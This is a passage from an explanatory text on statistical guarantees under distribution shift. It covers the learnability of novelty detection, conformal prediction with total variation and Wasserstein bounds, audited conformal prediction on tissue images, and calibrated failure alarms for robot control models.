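The theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of novelty, but not one that works for a particular kind. Fang and colleagues show that when a collection has a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance both on that distribution and on every novel distribution that may accompany it. They expect this condition to hold when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

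### What a known gap makes possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability means the developer can calculate in advance how many source examples are enough for every distribution in the collection. Non-uniform learnability means the algorithm keeps drawing source examples until it has enough for a reliable detector, but nobody can know beforehand how many that will be.

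Even this weaker guarantee is impossible if we assume only that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. Much as in the million-scan construction, the two can be so finely interleaved that an unseen input could be either. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule has an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on every non-overlapping pair of familiar and novel distributions. If 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, compared with a 10% risk for a detector that never flags anything. Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the family contains a perfect detector.

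The results improve with stronger assumptions:

| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Novel inputs lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the familiar or the novel density can change | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum diameter |
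| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

With a known gap $\tau$, the detector accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. This is nearest-neighbour detection with $k=1$, but the threshold comes from knowledge about novel inputs instead of a chosen false alarm rate on source data.

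The detector can need an enormous number of training examples. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube and $\tau=0.1$. Each training example covers at most a ball of radius 0.1, so to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the detector needs at least 31 examples with two features and at least 3.7 billion with ten. The images that people mislabelled in ImageNet also suggest that new classes aren't always far from familiar ones.

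Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have favourable properties such as these. That is plausible, but a hospital would have to know $\tau$ to use the guarantee, and its source scans can't show how close scans of a new disease will be to them.

### Guarantees for every nearby target

Another approach is to assume that the target is close to the source and prepare for the worst distribution within that distance. Total variation is the simplest distance to use. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

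$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, restate the standard conformal guarantee, which requires calibration and test data from the same distribution. Suppose a developer calibrates for 95% coverage on the source, and the joint distributions of inputs and labels differ by at most 0.05 in total variation. Coverage is an event, so its probability can fall by at most 0.05:

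$$Q\bigl(Y\in \hat C(X)\bigr) \ge P\bigl(Y\in \hat C(X)\bigr) - 0.05 \ge 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90.$$

The second inequality holds on average over calibration sets. It does not require a density ratio, a target sample, or the covariate shift assumption.

However, a distance of 0.05 would only allow the share of portable scans to rise from 10% to 15%. At the new hospital the share is 60%, so the distance is 0.5, and sets calibrated for 95% coverage would be guaranteed only 45%. To guarantee 90%, the developer would have to calibrate for 140% coverage, which is impossible.

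Total variation can also be large when every input changes only slightly. If all scans become slightly brighter, the old and new scans may not overlap at all, which makes the distance 1. The Wasserstein distance stays small in such cases because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the Wasserstein distance between source and target nonconformity scores is at most 0.001. The scores can then be paired so that their average difference is at most 0.001, which means at most 5% of the pairs can differ by 0.02 or more. A developer who calibrates for 95% coverage and raises the threshold by 0.02 therefore keeps at least 90% coverage on the target.

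The developer has to supply the distance in both cases. Source data can't provide it, because they are the same whether the target is identical to the source or completely different. Unlabelled target scans can show that the distance is greater than 0.05, for instance if 60% of them are portable, but they can't show that it is smaller. For example, if a changed disease definition reversed the label on 20% of scans, the total variation distance would be 0.2, and coverage could fall from 95% to 75% with no visible sign in the scans.

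A hospital with labelled target scans could detect the change, but it could also calibrate on them directly, without assuming a distance.

### Buying a guarantee with a few labels

Conformal prediction needs few labels for a valid guarantee. With nine labelled target scans, the highest nonconformity score is a valid threshold for 90% coverage, whatever the shift. The scans must be a random sample of those the classifier will meet, so a hospital can't use only the cases its doctors confirmed first. Coverage varies with the set of scans used, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for nine scans and about 3 points for 100.

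Average coverage can still hide poor coverage on the scans that the classifier finds hard. The method of Zhou and colleagues, audited conformal prediction, uses some of the labels to find those scans:

1. Divide the labelled target data at random into two parts.
2. On one part, train an audit model to predict whether the existing classifier is right about each input. Its inputs can include the classifier's confidence, distances from the training data and trust scores.
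3. Use the audit model to correct the classifier's probabilities or to group inputs by reliability.
4. Calibrate the prediction sets on the other part.

With two classes, if the classifier predicts "healthy" and the audit model gives it a 60% chance of being right, the corrected probabilities in step 3 are 60% healthy and 40% diseased. The resulting sets have guaranteed average coverage on the target even if the audit model is poor.

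The grouped version also guarantees coverage within each group that the audit model defines. The guarantee is weaker for the groups that matter, which are defined by the classifier's true reliability. When the intended coverage is 90%, the guarantee for a true group falls by 1.1 times the share of all inputs that the audit model misgroups, divided by the true group's share of all inputs. If the classifier is truly unreliable on 10% of scans and the audit model misgroups 2% of all scans, the guarantee for the unreliable group falls by 22 percentage points to 68%.

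Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. They trained the classifier on images from one hospital, then used a target set with 90% of its images from that hospital and 10% from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 labelled target images. Every method, including ordinary conformal prediction, reached 90% coverage on average, so the target labels alone were enough for the basic guarantee. The audit improved coverage on images that the classifier often misclassified, while keeping the sets about as small as the ordinary ones. Retraining the classifier on the same labels gave overly large sets that hardly distinguished easy images from hard ones.

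The shift in this test was mild because nine tenths of the target came from the original hospital. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train with very few labels, especially because the method must split them between training and calibration.

### Certified alarms on robots

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) show what can happen to a guarantee when the calibration data don't come from the target. They trained a small network, VLA-TuG, to use the internal features of a robot's control model to raise an alarm before the robot fails. The alarm threshold has to keep the false alarm rate on successful attempts within a set maximum and detect at least a minimum share of failures by the time they begin.

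The calibration procedure, Learn-then-Test, searches for thresholds that meet both targets with at least 90% probability, and abstains if it finds none. Even a perfect alarm can fail this test if there is too little data. For a single candidate threshold and a false alarm limit of 10%, the procedure needs at least 22 successful attempts without an alarm, because $0.9^{22}\approx0.098$ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1.

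Podolinsky and colleagues ran 14 simulated tests, each with its own split into seen and unseen tasks. The procedure abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the false alarm limit, which ranged from 15% to 50%. The table shows how often the targets were met in the remaining runs, and compares these results with those of a common conformal method that always returns a threshold and has no target for detecting failures.

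| | Learn-then-Test, certified runs | Conformal threshold, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm target met, seen tasks | 100% | 57–71% |
| False alarm target met, unseen tasks | 40–86% | At most 21% |
| Early detection target met, seen tasks | 100% | No target |
| Early detection target met, unseen tasks | 57–90% | No target |

The guarantee applies only to new attempts at the seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the targets held in many runs, but no theorem guarantees this. The percentages are imprecise because only seven to ten runs received a certificate at these limits, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe these percentages as trends. The comparison somewhat favours Learn-then-Test, since its figures exclude the runs on which it abstained, which may have been the hardest.

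The two targets together also give a lower bound on how many alarms are genuine. If a share $\pi$ of attempts fail, the false alarm rate is at most $a$ and the detection rate is at least $b$, the share of genuine alarms is at least

$$\frac{\pi b}{\pi b+(1-\pi)a}.$$

With $\pi=0.5$, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.4$, this is 67%. If only 10% of attempts fail, the same rates guarantee 18%. A developer therefore needs to know how often the robot will fail on its new tasks and whether the two rates still hold there.

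Podolinsky and colleagues present the abstentions as an advantage, because a developer learns before deployment that the system can't support the requested rates. This is better than a threshold that misses its target without warning. But all the calibration attempts came from seen tasks, so an abstention means the alarm was too weak or there was too little data on those tasks. An unfamiliar next task for the robot can't trigger an abstention.
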